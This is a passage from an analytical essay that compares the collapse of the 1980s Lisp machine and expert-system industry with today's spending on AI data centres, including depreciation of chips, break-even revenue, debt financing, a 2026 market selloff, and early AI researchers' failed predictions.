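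Symbolics had been cutting its prices throughout. Phillips reports that the price of a machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, or about 19% a year. INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) lists the main model at $59,000 to $84,000. In 1988 Symbolics machines cost $36,000 to $125,000, while a Sun workstation that could run Lisp well enough for development started at $14,000.

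Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection on 27 January 1993, according to its filing with the US securities regulator (Symbolics, 1996). It sold nearly all its assets in 1995 for about $535,000. Shareholders and ordinary creditors, who had claimed some $11.7 million, could expect nothing.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

Sun and Apollo sold workstations to engineers of every kind, so they could spread their costs over many more machines than Lisp machine makers could. If a new computer costs $30 million to design, that adds $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sells 3,000 of them, but only $300 if it sells 100,000. David Moon, a Symbolics engineer, said that 3,000 machines a year had once counted as a big success. The workstation makers could also buy processors from Motorola and others, whose customers paid for rapid improvement. One generation of Symbolics machines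 was two years late. By the common rule that chips double in performance every eighteen months, which Phillips uses, rivals became about 2.5 times as fast during that delay.

Lisp software improved at the same time. New techniques let ordinary processors run Lisp in a way Weinreb calls "good enough for most purposes", though not quite as well as his own company's machines. Workstation buyers also got a growing stock of Unix programs that ran on several manufacturers' machines, and they could use the same computer for other work.

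*Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal GigaMos Systems table from about December 1987, lists a time of 0.60 seconds for the Symbolics 3600 on a short test of function calls, against 0.24 for a Sun 3 and 0.08 for the newer Sun 4. GigaMos had bought the remains of Lisp Machines Inc., Symbolics' first rival. The 3600 was several years old by then, and such tests are a poor guide to how well a machine runs a large program that creates a lot of garbage. The article that Horton reprinted still rated the best Lisp machines faster than workstations in May 1988.

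Buyers had begun to look elsewhere before that. In February 1987, an AI group at NASA's Ames Research Center, which owned seven Symbolics machines, asked other users whether to buy more or switch to alternatives such as Sun and Apollo (*Best LISPM/WorkStation?*, 1987).

The higher price of a Lisp machine was easier to justify for programmers than for people who only ran finished programs. If a programmer cost $100,000 a year with overheads and kept a machine for three years, the cheapest Symbolics had to raise productivity by only about 7% to justify paying $22,000 more than for a Sun, and the most expensive had to raise it by 37%. If Noftsker's tenfold claim had been anywhere near true, hardly any laboratory should have switched. But a bank that wanted to put a finished program on 100 desks would have paid an extra $2.2 million and gained almost nothing, since its staff would never write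 Lisp. Symbolics could survive for a while by selling to programmers, but there weren't enough of them. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought the company was doomed from the start for this reason.

Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics's management. The company built its own monitors, quarrelled over strategy and refused to sell its excellent software separately from the hardware until it was too late. Weinreb agrees with much of this, and adds that the company had long leases on offices it didn't need. He disputes their claim that the Star Wars missile defence programme paid for many of the machines. He says that DARPA did, and that DARPA's cuts in the late 1980s hurt.

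Bad management can't be the main explanation, though, because every other maker failed too. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Xerox moved its AI business into a separate company in 1988 and shut it the next year. Texas Instruments, which was large enough to sell at a loss, gave up in 1991, even though its Lisp hardware had been improving quickly. Its 1988 model sold for $15,000–$25,000 and had two and a half times the performance of its $40,000 machine from 1984.

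### The companies that sold expert-system tools

The best-known sellers of expert-system tools, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, had committed to Lisp to varying degrees. In 1985 IntelliCorp's main product cost $60,000 and required a Lisp machine. Corporate computing departments then had to connect the system to databases written in other languages, and few of their staff could program in Lisp.

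Inference lost business to NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had bought its tool, ART, but needed a version for ordinary computers. NASA wrote a clone called CLIPS and licensed it cheaply to industry. Inference then converted ART to run on almost every kind of computer, relied on consulting from 1988 to 1990, and later moved into software for call centres. Carnegie Group also depended on custom work, which brought in 90% of its revenue in 1986. A British firm bought it for $35 million in 1998. IntelliCorp made its last profit in 1989. A buyer agreed to pay $34 million for it in 1991, then pulled out.

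Meanwhile, customers were still building expert systems. The trade newsletter *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) estimated that American sales of expert-system tools rose from $67.5 million in 1988 to $80.5 million in 1989. Sales of tools for mainframes, the large central computers that companies already owned, doubled to $22 million. Lisp workstations made up only about a fifth of the hardware in use for expert systems, and customers had probably bought most of those before 1989, according to the newsletter.

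The newsletter admitted that its methods were less than scientific, and its readers were people who built expert systems. It also announced that the AI winter was over, which was badly wrong. But its figures show two separate events that histories tend to treat as one. Lisp machines lost their market from 1987 because customers could do the same work on cheaper computers. The wider expert-system business shrank in the 1990s mainly because companies could not keep the systems up to date, as the last section described, and cheaper hardware did not solve that problem. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, makes a comparison with relational databases, which university-linked start-ups were also selling in the 1980s and which grew into a thriving industry.

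### Open-weight models and falling prices

The nearest equivalent of a Symbolics machine today is a leading closed model, which customers can use only through its developer. The equivalent of a Sun workstation is an open-weight model, which any cloud company can run and sell for little more than the cost of computing.

The price of any given level of AI ability falls quickly. Stanford's AI Index reported that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, and that a model small enough to run on one high-end home graphics card could match the best models from about a year earlier.

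Whether customers switch depends on the work. The task from the last section takes a person 10 hours by hand and 2 hours to check. If a closed model succeeds half the time and an open one 40% of the time, the closed model saves an extra hour on average, worth $100 if staff cost $100 an hour. Few customers would give that up to save a few dollars on tokens. But if an email would take a person three minutes, and the models succeed 99.5% and 99% of the time, the better one is worth only 2.5 cents more per email. A customer who pays 5 cents for it instead of half a cent loses 2 cents on each email.

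Developers of closed models can therefore keep charging high prices only for work that cheap models do noticeably worse, and the range of such work keeps changing. If a new model costs $3 billion to develop and a cheap rival matches it after a year, the new model has to earn $250 million a month above its running costs to recover that cost before then. If the rival takes six months, the new model has to earn $500 million a month. In practice, customers don't all leave at once. Some want support or a supplier they trust with their data, and many won't use Chinese models at all.

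The supply of cheap substitutes for closed AI models is less secure than the supply of Sun's computers was. Symbolics's competitors, such as Sun, made money from every computer they sold. Many developers of open-weight models give them away and rely on a parent company or investors to pay for the next one. Some also train their models on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation, so those models might improve more slowly if the closed developers cut back.

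If open-weight models won out over closed ones, that would hurt closed developers and their investors, but not necessarily chip makers, because open models need chips too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for a comparable one. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. But its revenue rose by about 65%, to roughly $216 billion, in the fiscal year that began that week.

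Cheaper AI raises total spending only if use grows more than enough to offset the lower price. If the price drops by 90%, spending rises by half if use grows fifteenfold, but falls by a fifth if use grows only eightfold. So far use has grown fast enough, but Nvidia's sales were already rising steeply before DeepSeek, so we can't conclude from this one episode that the price cut caused the growth.

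### Nvidia and its customers' own chips

Senator points out that manufacturers made the specialised hardware of the 1980s in small amounts and sold it mostly to research laboratories, while today's comes from some of the best-funded corporations. About 7,000 Lisp machines were in use worldwide by 1988, whereas companies have now sold millions of AI chips. Nvidia now has the advantages that Sun had then, money and fast improvement. Its chips are also fairly general, since they can run almost any neural network as well as graphics and scientific software.

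The threat to Nvidia comes from its largest customers, which design their own, more specialised chips, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia keeps more than 70% of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so a big customer can save a lot of money by designing its own chip, even a worse one.

Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip that costs $7,500 to make. A customer spends $2 billion designing its own chip, which costs the same to make but is half as fast. Replacing one Nvidia chip takes two of these, which cost $15,000 and so save the customer $15,000. The customer breaks even after replacing about 133,000 Nvidia chips. Twice as many chips also need more power and space, which raises that number. A hyperscaler can reach it, but a university or a start-up never could. Companies that design chips can also sell the use of them to others, as Google did in October 2025,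 when Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of its chips.

Nvidia's main protection is its software, which most AI programmers know and other chips don't run directly. In the 1980s, Unix weakened a similar advantage held by computer makers because it let programs move between machines. If tools for moving models between chips became equally good, Nvidia would have to cut its prices, which would hurt its shareholders but make computing cheaper for model developers.

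### How quickly chips lose value

Companies that buy chips spread the cost over the years they expect to use them, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose a company spends $30 billion on chips. In the first year it takes in $16 billion from them and pays $4 billion for power and other running costs. As better chips arrive, its revenue falls by 20% a year while the running costs stay the same. The table compares its profits, in billions of dollars, if it spreads the cost over six years ($5 billion a year) or three ($10 billion a year).

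| Year | Revenue minus running costs | Profit, six-year schedule | Profit, three-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 1.2 | −3.8 |
| 4 | 4.2 | −0.8 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.6 | −2.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −3.8 | 1.2 |
| Total | 35.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the chips last six years, the company makes $5 billion on either schedule. After three years, though, it has reported a $12 billion profit on the six-year schedule or a $3 billion loss on the three-year one. If it then has to scrap the chips, it has lost $3 billion either way. On the six-year schedule it must write off the remaining $15 billion at once, which wipes out all the profit it has reported.

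The large cloud companies have mostly depreciated their servers over five to six years. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. That November the investor Michael Burry argued that these schedules would understate depreciation across the industry by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, because new chips come out every two or three years. Nvidia's finance chief answered that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use.

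Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying that old chips stay useful, but a chip is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs in power and upkeep, and the current shortage of computing power helps old chips do that. The evidence is thin mainly because the industry is young. If the total stock of computing power has grown 2.6-fold a year, only about 6% of it is more than three years old. Nobody yet knows what a six-year-old chip will earn when newer ones are plentiful.

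Faster depreciation would hurt the companies that own data centres first, then their lenders. Chip makers would gain if owners replaced old chips sooner, but would lose much more if owners decided new ones could not pay for themselves. Cheaper models could add to the problem if they cut what each chip earns and use did not grow enough to compensate. Chip owners, chip makers and model developers would then lose money at the same time, leaving less to spend on training new models. The 1980s had no close equivalent, because companies could abandon Lisp machines and keep building expert systems on computers that other customers were paying to improve.

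## Can AI revenue pay for the data centres?

Today's AI industry pays for its own hardware but does not earn enough to cover the cost. Revenue could catch up in two or three years if it grows at even half the pace of last summer, and companies have borrowed and signed contracts on the assumption that it will. If growth falls well short of that, lenders and suppliers will lose money along with the AI companies, and a funding downturn could follow even while the models keep improving.

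### Capital spending and commitments

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025 on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). For 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than in 2025. Some of this spending is for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing.

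The companies have promised far more for later years. By late October, Bloomberg had counted over $3 trillion of commitments at those four companies and Oracle, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). That total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports two official counts of promises that do not yet appear as debt in company accounts. The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion at seven technology companies, and the European Central Bank (ECB) found more than $4 trillion at eight, including Nvidia and Anthropic. The three counts overlap, so they can't be added.

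The ECB cites forecasts that capital spending by America's biggest technology firms will total about $5.5 trillion by 2030 (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*).

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Press reports often present an AI company's run rate as its revenue. A run rate is recent sales, perhaps a single month's, scaled up to a year. Quartz (2026) gave Anthropic's revenue for 2025 as $10 billion, which is close to its run rate at the end of that year. The prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public shows 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

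The table uses prospectus figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given | $1.7 billion loss |
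| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and on $5 billion of compute that it rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Excluding the donation charge and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter.

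Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but this was mostly an accounting effect. The company had borrowed through notes that lenders can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash.

OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts. According to press reports collected in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026), its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, when it had expected nearly 20% more. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and reports a share of its results. Microsoft's accounts for the quarter to September 2025 implied that OpenAI lost roughly $12 billion that quarter, but this figure is more than a year old and may include one-off charges.

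Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, so the two companies together earn about $118 billion.

### A break-even calculation

To break even, a data centre has to earn back its cost, plus a return for the people who put up the money, before it wears out. The revenue it needs each year is:

revenue = K × c ÷ m, where c = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

K is capital spending, n is how many years the assets last, r is the yearly cost of capital, and m is the margin, the share of each dollar of revenue left after power, staff and other running costs. Like a mortgage payment, c is the fixed amount a borrower pays each year, per dollar borrowed, to repay a loan with interest in n years.

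This estimate for the four hyperscalers' $740 billion for 2026 assumes a 10% cost of capital. If chips take 60% of the money and last five years, and buildings and power equipment last twenty, the yearly charge is about the same as for a single asset lasting seven years. That makes c, the yearly charge per dollar invested, about 0.205. The companies would then need $152 billion a year after running costs for seven years, or $253 billion of annual revenue at a 60% margin.

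| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| Seven-year life, 60% margin, 10% cost of capital | $253 billion |
| Cost of capital 14% | $288 billion |
| Margin 40% | $380 billion |
| Four-year life | $389 billion |
| All three changes together | $635 billion |

Higher interest rates raise the revenue needed to pay for the data centres much less than thinner profit margins or shorter chip lives do, which is why investors argue so much about how fast chips lose value.

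Including the $410 billion from 2025 raises the target to $394 billion a year, more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn. This comparison is rough, because hyperscalers also sell their own AI services and use AI to improve search and advertising, and part of their capital spending is unrelated to AI. The target would be higher if it included spending by Oracle and the smaller "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power for AI. Anthropic's payments to Google for computing are not extra revenue, because they come out of what Anthropic's customers pay.

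If the two companies' revenue grew by 20% a quarter, less than half of Anthropic's latest rate, it would reach $394 billion in under two years. At 10% a quarter, it would take a little over three years. Another $1 trillion of spending in 2027 would raise the target to about $736 billion, which revenue would reach in two and a half years at 20% and in nearly five at 10%. By then many of the chips from 2025 would be close to worn out, and the companies would still have to make up the shortfall from the years in between. Roughly speaking, the spending would therefore be a sound investment at 20% quarterly growth and a very bad one at 10%.

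Customers would also need large gains to justify the spending. If employers paid the $394 billion on behalf of 200 million office workers who cost $60,000 a year each, they would pay $1,970 per worker, which makes sense only if AI raises a worker's output by more than 3.3%. The executives that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over three years. Programmers gain far more, but there are far fewer of them.

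### How the companies finance the build-out

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of profits. The ECB found that this year free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capital spending, turned negative for most of the American hyperscalers. They have been issuing bonds to make up the difference, and the extra interest lenders demand on those bonds has risen.

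They also sign leases on data centres that other companies own. The owners borrow from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies), using the promised rent to back the loans. Under American accounting rules, the tenant records a lease as a liability only when the building comes into use. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture that is 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, so the debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. The venture's bonds were rated A+ but paid 6.58% interest.

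Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave and has backed loans for customers' data centres. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 of these circular deals, in which nearly $1 trillion of shares and debt supported about $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to 凤凰网's article *AI会重蹈互联网泡沫覆辙吗？* (2026).

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a model developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of gross profit, and owns $10 billion of the developer's shares. But it has $3 billion less cash, and nobody outside the deal has paid for anything. If the developer then finds paying customers, both companies do well. If the developer fails, the chip maker writes off the shares, which wipes out the reported profit and leaves it $3 billion worse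 off.

Such deals can make sense, since a supplier may know its customers' prospects better than a bank does. But they hide how much demand comes from outside these arrangements. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing was "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

### How trouble at one company could spread

A model developer whose revenue disappoints still has to pay for the computing power it has reserved. By the autumn, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its current annual revenue. Its customers have made no comparable commitments, and many pay for what they use and could cut back within weeks.

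If a large developer could not pay its rent, the data centre owner would lose the income it needs to service its own debt. Lenders would take losses and charge the next borrower more, or refuse to lend. New projects would stop, and chip orders would fall. Chip makers would lose sales, and their stakes in customers would lose value. Alphabet and Amazon would also have to report losses on their Anthropic shares, whose rising value has been adding to their profits. The ECB thinks banks have little direct exposure to AI assets but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders.

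Lichtenberg compares the hidden commitments with those of Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets back from investment vehicles it had set up off its own books. The ECB expects a similar but slower process if AI earnings disappoint. As each leased data centre opened, its debt would appear on a hyperscaler's balance sheet, and credit ratings would gradually suffer. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon differ greatly from many mortgage borrowers in 2007 because they have profitable businesses to pay from. The neoclouds are more vulnerable because they have borrowed heavily and depend on a few customers.

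### The market fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. At the end of the month, Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day and Intel's 29%, the worst day on record for both. In *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, a Wall Street Journal article, Lang and Uberti (2026) trace Alphabet's fall partly to slower growth in search advertising as users turned to its "AI mode". They trace Intel's to weak sales of personal computers, which had become more expensive because the AI boom drove up the price of memory chips.

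On 5 November, the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 4.4%. The Nasdaq fell 5.5%, leaving it 11.9% below its record. The hundred largest Nasdaq companies lost about $2.3 trillion of market value, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet each fell between 2% and 4%.

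Two days earlier the Democrats had won both houses of Congress and voters had rejected data centres in many local ballots. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data centre capacity America was due to add in 2028. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors were already worried about the return on AI spending and about neoclouds, which had found it harder to raise money since interest rates rose in late summer. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record. Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, said he now expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, though he still expected spending to exceed $1 trillion that year (quoted in Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). Economic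 data published that day were fairly good, so fear of a general recession probably was not the main cause of the selloff.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78. The company and some existing shareholders eventually sold about 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing ever, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, on a day when the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). By the fourth trading day they had fallen below $83.

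The Nasdaq fell 10% that week, its worst week since 2020. Nvidia's shares fell 23%, mostly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal. They fell even though the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before. The American government was also paying nearly 5% to borrow for ten years, and high interest rates make distant profits worth less to investors today. Shares recovered part of the loss after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

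On 4 December, the Nasdaq fell another 2.4% and the S&P 500 1.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). The falls followed reports that Nvidia would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue target because demand from businesses and consumers was slowing. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest price in more than three years, and shares in CoreWeave, which has OpenAI as a customer, fell 12%. OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

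Anthropic's shares rose 4% that day. Investors apparently thought that OpenAI's problem was at least partly specific to OpenAI, and that a rival might gain from it. The Nasdaq ended the day about half a per cent below its close on 5 November, little changed after a volatile month.

### The comparison with 2000

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, Wall Street Journal, 22 November 2026) compared how far well-known technology shares fell from their highs in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst, and in 2026.

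| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| S&P 500 index | almost 15% | 12% |

The seven companies' shares fell by an average of 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. The similarity is a little misleading. Mackintosh chose companies that still exist, so the list omits the start-ups that went bankrupt after 2000. It covers suppliers of hardware and software and, apart from Oracle, none of the big buyers of data centres. Shares in the hyperscalers had fallen 27% from their peak by early November, about half as much.

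The dot-com crash of 2000 helped cause a recession the next year, technology shares fell again, and by October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78% of its value. Mackintosh thinks the big difference so far is that there has been no recession this time.

In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) expects that difference to disappear if AI proves to be a bubble, though he does not try to settle whether it is one. He argues that a burst would "almost surely cause a recession", probably worse than the one after the 1990s boom, with unemployment staying high for several years. His forecast of a slow recovery fits the historical record. His forecast of a recession is less certain, because a fall in share prices need not stop construction, and in early December most companies had not announced large cuts in capital spending. But such cuts would remove one of the main sources of recent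 American growth, and then he would probably be right.

Telephone companies are a closer parallel to today's hyperscalers than dot-com websites are. American investment in communications equipment rose from about $62 billion in 1996 to $135 billion in 2000, then shrank for several quarters. Many of the builders went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up with their networks. That investment took four years to a little more than double, whereas the hyperscalers planned to raise their capital spending by up to 80% in 2026 alone. The hyperscalers' assets would also lose more of their value if demand came late. A fibre-optic cable can lie unused for a decade and still work well, but a ten-year-old AI chip would probably not be worth the electricity needed to run it.

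### The case that growth justifies the spending

There is far better evidence of demand for AI than there was for most dot-com companies' products. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was twelve times that of a year earlier. It had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and brought in $11.6 billion. More than 1,900 customers had spent over $1 million with it in the previous year, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

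Anthropic also rented $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in one quarter, which a company does only if it has more work than its own capacity can handle. Its margin should rise when cheaper long-term contracts replace the short-term ones. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing then brought in most of another $81 billion, so it can survive several bad years.

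The largest spenders are in an even stronger position. Many dot-com companies had no profits and went under when investors stopped buying their shares, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon earn money from software, advertising and cloud computing. The ECB acknowledges that the largest cloud companies' earnings have so far broadly kept pace with expectations. These companies can also cut spending, which Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, thinks would free up cash and make the boom last longer. If a project fails, other companies can use its computing power.

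On this view, higher interest rates, an election and a scandal at one company caused most of the autumn fall, and none of these affects how useful AI is. The break-even calculation also partly supports the optimists. The revenue needed to cover the 2025 and 2026 spending is high, but revenue could reach that level in under two years with much slower growth than Anthropic has had so far.

### The case that this is a bubble

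Companies investing in AI could lose money even if the technology works. Krugman doubts that they will capture enough of the gains to cover their costs. When rivals sell similar products, competition passes most of the benefit to customers. Anthropic's accounts show early signs of this, with price cuts and discounts reducing third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) also reports an ECB warning that cheaper models could upset investors' expectations.

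Revenue growth is also slowing. Anthropic's fell from 144% to 47% between one quarter and the next. OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion, well short of the nearly $60 billion it forecast. This is a problem because the company has raised money and signed contracts based on such forecasts.

Companies are also spending before the revenue arrives, and increasingly with borrowed money. They can cut a research budget in a month but can't cancel a fifteen-year lease as easily. The ECB warns that a debt-funded boom can end in overbuilding and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy.

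Share prices could fall a long way without any bubble, according to research described in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (Randall, August 2026). In a simple model where profits grow at a steady rate forever, a share is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors want and that growth rate. With a required return of 9% and growth of 6%, it is worth 33 times next year's profit. If expected growth slips to 5%, it is worth 25 times, a quarter less. A one-point rise in the required return has the same effect. Fast-growing companies are the most sensitive to such changes, so the autumn's prices are poor evidence for or against a bubble.

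EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes several ways technology booms have ended. In one, the technology takes longer than expected to pay off, as railways did. In another, it pays off for its users but not for its builders. The second looks more likely for AI now, because revenue is growing and capabilities are improving while prices fall and debts rise. That outcome would bankrupt some companies and cut spending on new models, but customers would keep using AI, perhaps more cheaply.

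The optimists have better evidence about demand, and the sceptics have better evidence about timing. If revenue grows by 20% a quarter for two more years, the autumn of 2026 will look like a panic in hindsight. If it grows by 10% a quarter, the hyperscalers could probably absorb the losses, but several neoclouds and perhaps one large model developer could not.

### What is different from the 1980s

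Forecasters expected the expert-systems market to reach $4 billion, but it reached only about a tenth of that. Today's industry can't miss by as much on the data centres built in 2025 and 2026. They need $394 billion in revenue a year, and Anthropic and OpenAI already earn three times a tenth of that, or three times $39 billion. But if companies build all $5.5 trillion worth of data centres planned by 2030, the same formula gives a target of about $1.9 trillion a year. A tenth of that is $190 billion, only 60% more than the two companies earn now. An error as large as that of the 1980s is therefore possible for the full build-out, although growth would have to stop almost immediately.

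The AI industry is much larger now than in the 1980s. Anthropic earned four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as forecasters once hoped the whole expert-systems industry would earn, and Symbolics took in only $114 million in its best year. The 1980s boom was too small for its collapse to affect the rest of the economy. Hyperscalers now spend so much that a sudden stop would hurt builders, power companies and chip factories with no other connection to AI.

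AI is financed with more debt now than in the 1980s, when AI companies lived mostly on investors' money and government contracts. When Symbolics failed, its shareholders and ordinary creditors claimed $11.7 million. Today lenders have put many billions into AI, some of it through funds that hold pension and insurance savings. If they lost heavily, they would probably become reluctant to finance even sound AI companies, so a failure in one part of the industry could cut off money to the rest.

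The main reason to expect a milder outcome is that today's customers are more likely to keep buying. In the 1980s many buyers were corporate laboratories running experiments or research groups with DARPA money, and most stopped buying when the experiment or grant ended. Anthropic's customers are mostly businesses that have raised their spending after trying the product, and a fall in its share price gives them no reason to stop. If investors lost confidence, AI developers could still earn tens of billions of dollars a year from their existing models, though they would have much less to spend on training new ones.

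## Did broken promises cause the winters, and are today's promises being kept?

Broken promises did most harm to AI in the past when the funder had a better use for the money. Early researchers did promise far too much, and histories of AI often blame the winters on their failed forecasts. But funders often kept paying after a deadline had passed, and DARPA once ended a speech programme that had arguably met its target. The money for today's data centres also depends on forecasts. Since 2023, AI companies have missed many of the dates they forecast for driverless cars, drugs and office work, while AI has reached research-level mathematics decades sooner than researchers expected.

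### What the early researchers predicted

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics took seriously. As Garvey recounts, the mathematician Richard Bellman called these statements "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that responsible scientists had a duty to alert society to developments only a decade away.

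Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, was that "within twenty years" machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such quotations to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate this prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs where they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face.

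That context softens Simon's forecast about jobs but not his forecast about machines. Comparative advantage would apply even if machines were better at everything, because people would do the work at which machines beat them by the smallest margin. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Simon also wrote that year that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years".

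| Date | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | Missed |
| 1962 | The mathematician I. J. Good | Machines will take over scientific research around 1978 | Missed; in 1970 Good moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years |
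| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Researchers will have "substantially solved" the problem of AI within a generation | Missed |
| 1970 | Minsky, according to Life magazine | A machine will match an average person in three to eight years | Missed; Minsky denied saying it |

The Life prediction comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then teach itself until its powers were "incalculable". Other researchers supposedly told Darrach to allow fifteen years.

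Minsky wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and said in a 1997 book that Darrach had made up the quotation. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a corridor. The article opens with a detailed scene in which the robot pushes a ramp to a platform and climbs it, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge, said his group was changing computers at the time and never showed Darrach anything.

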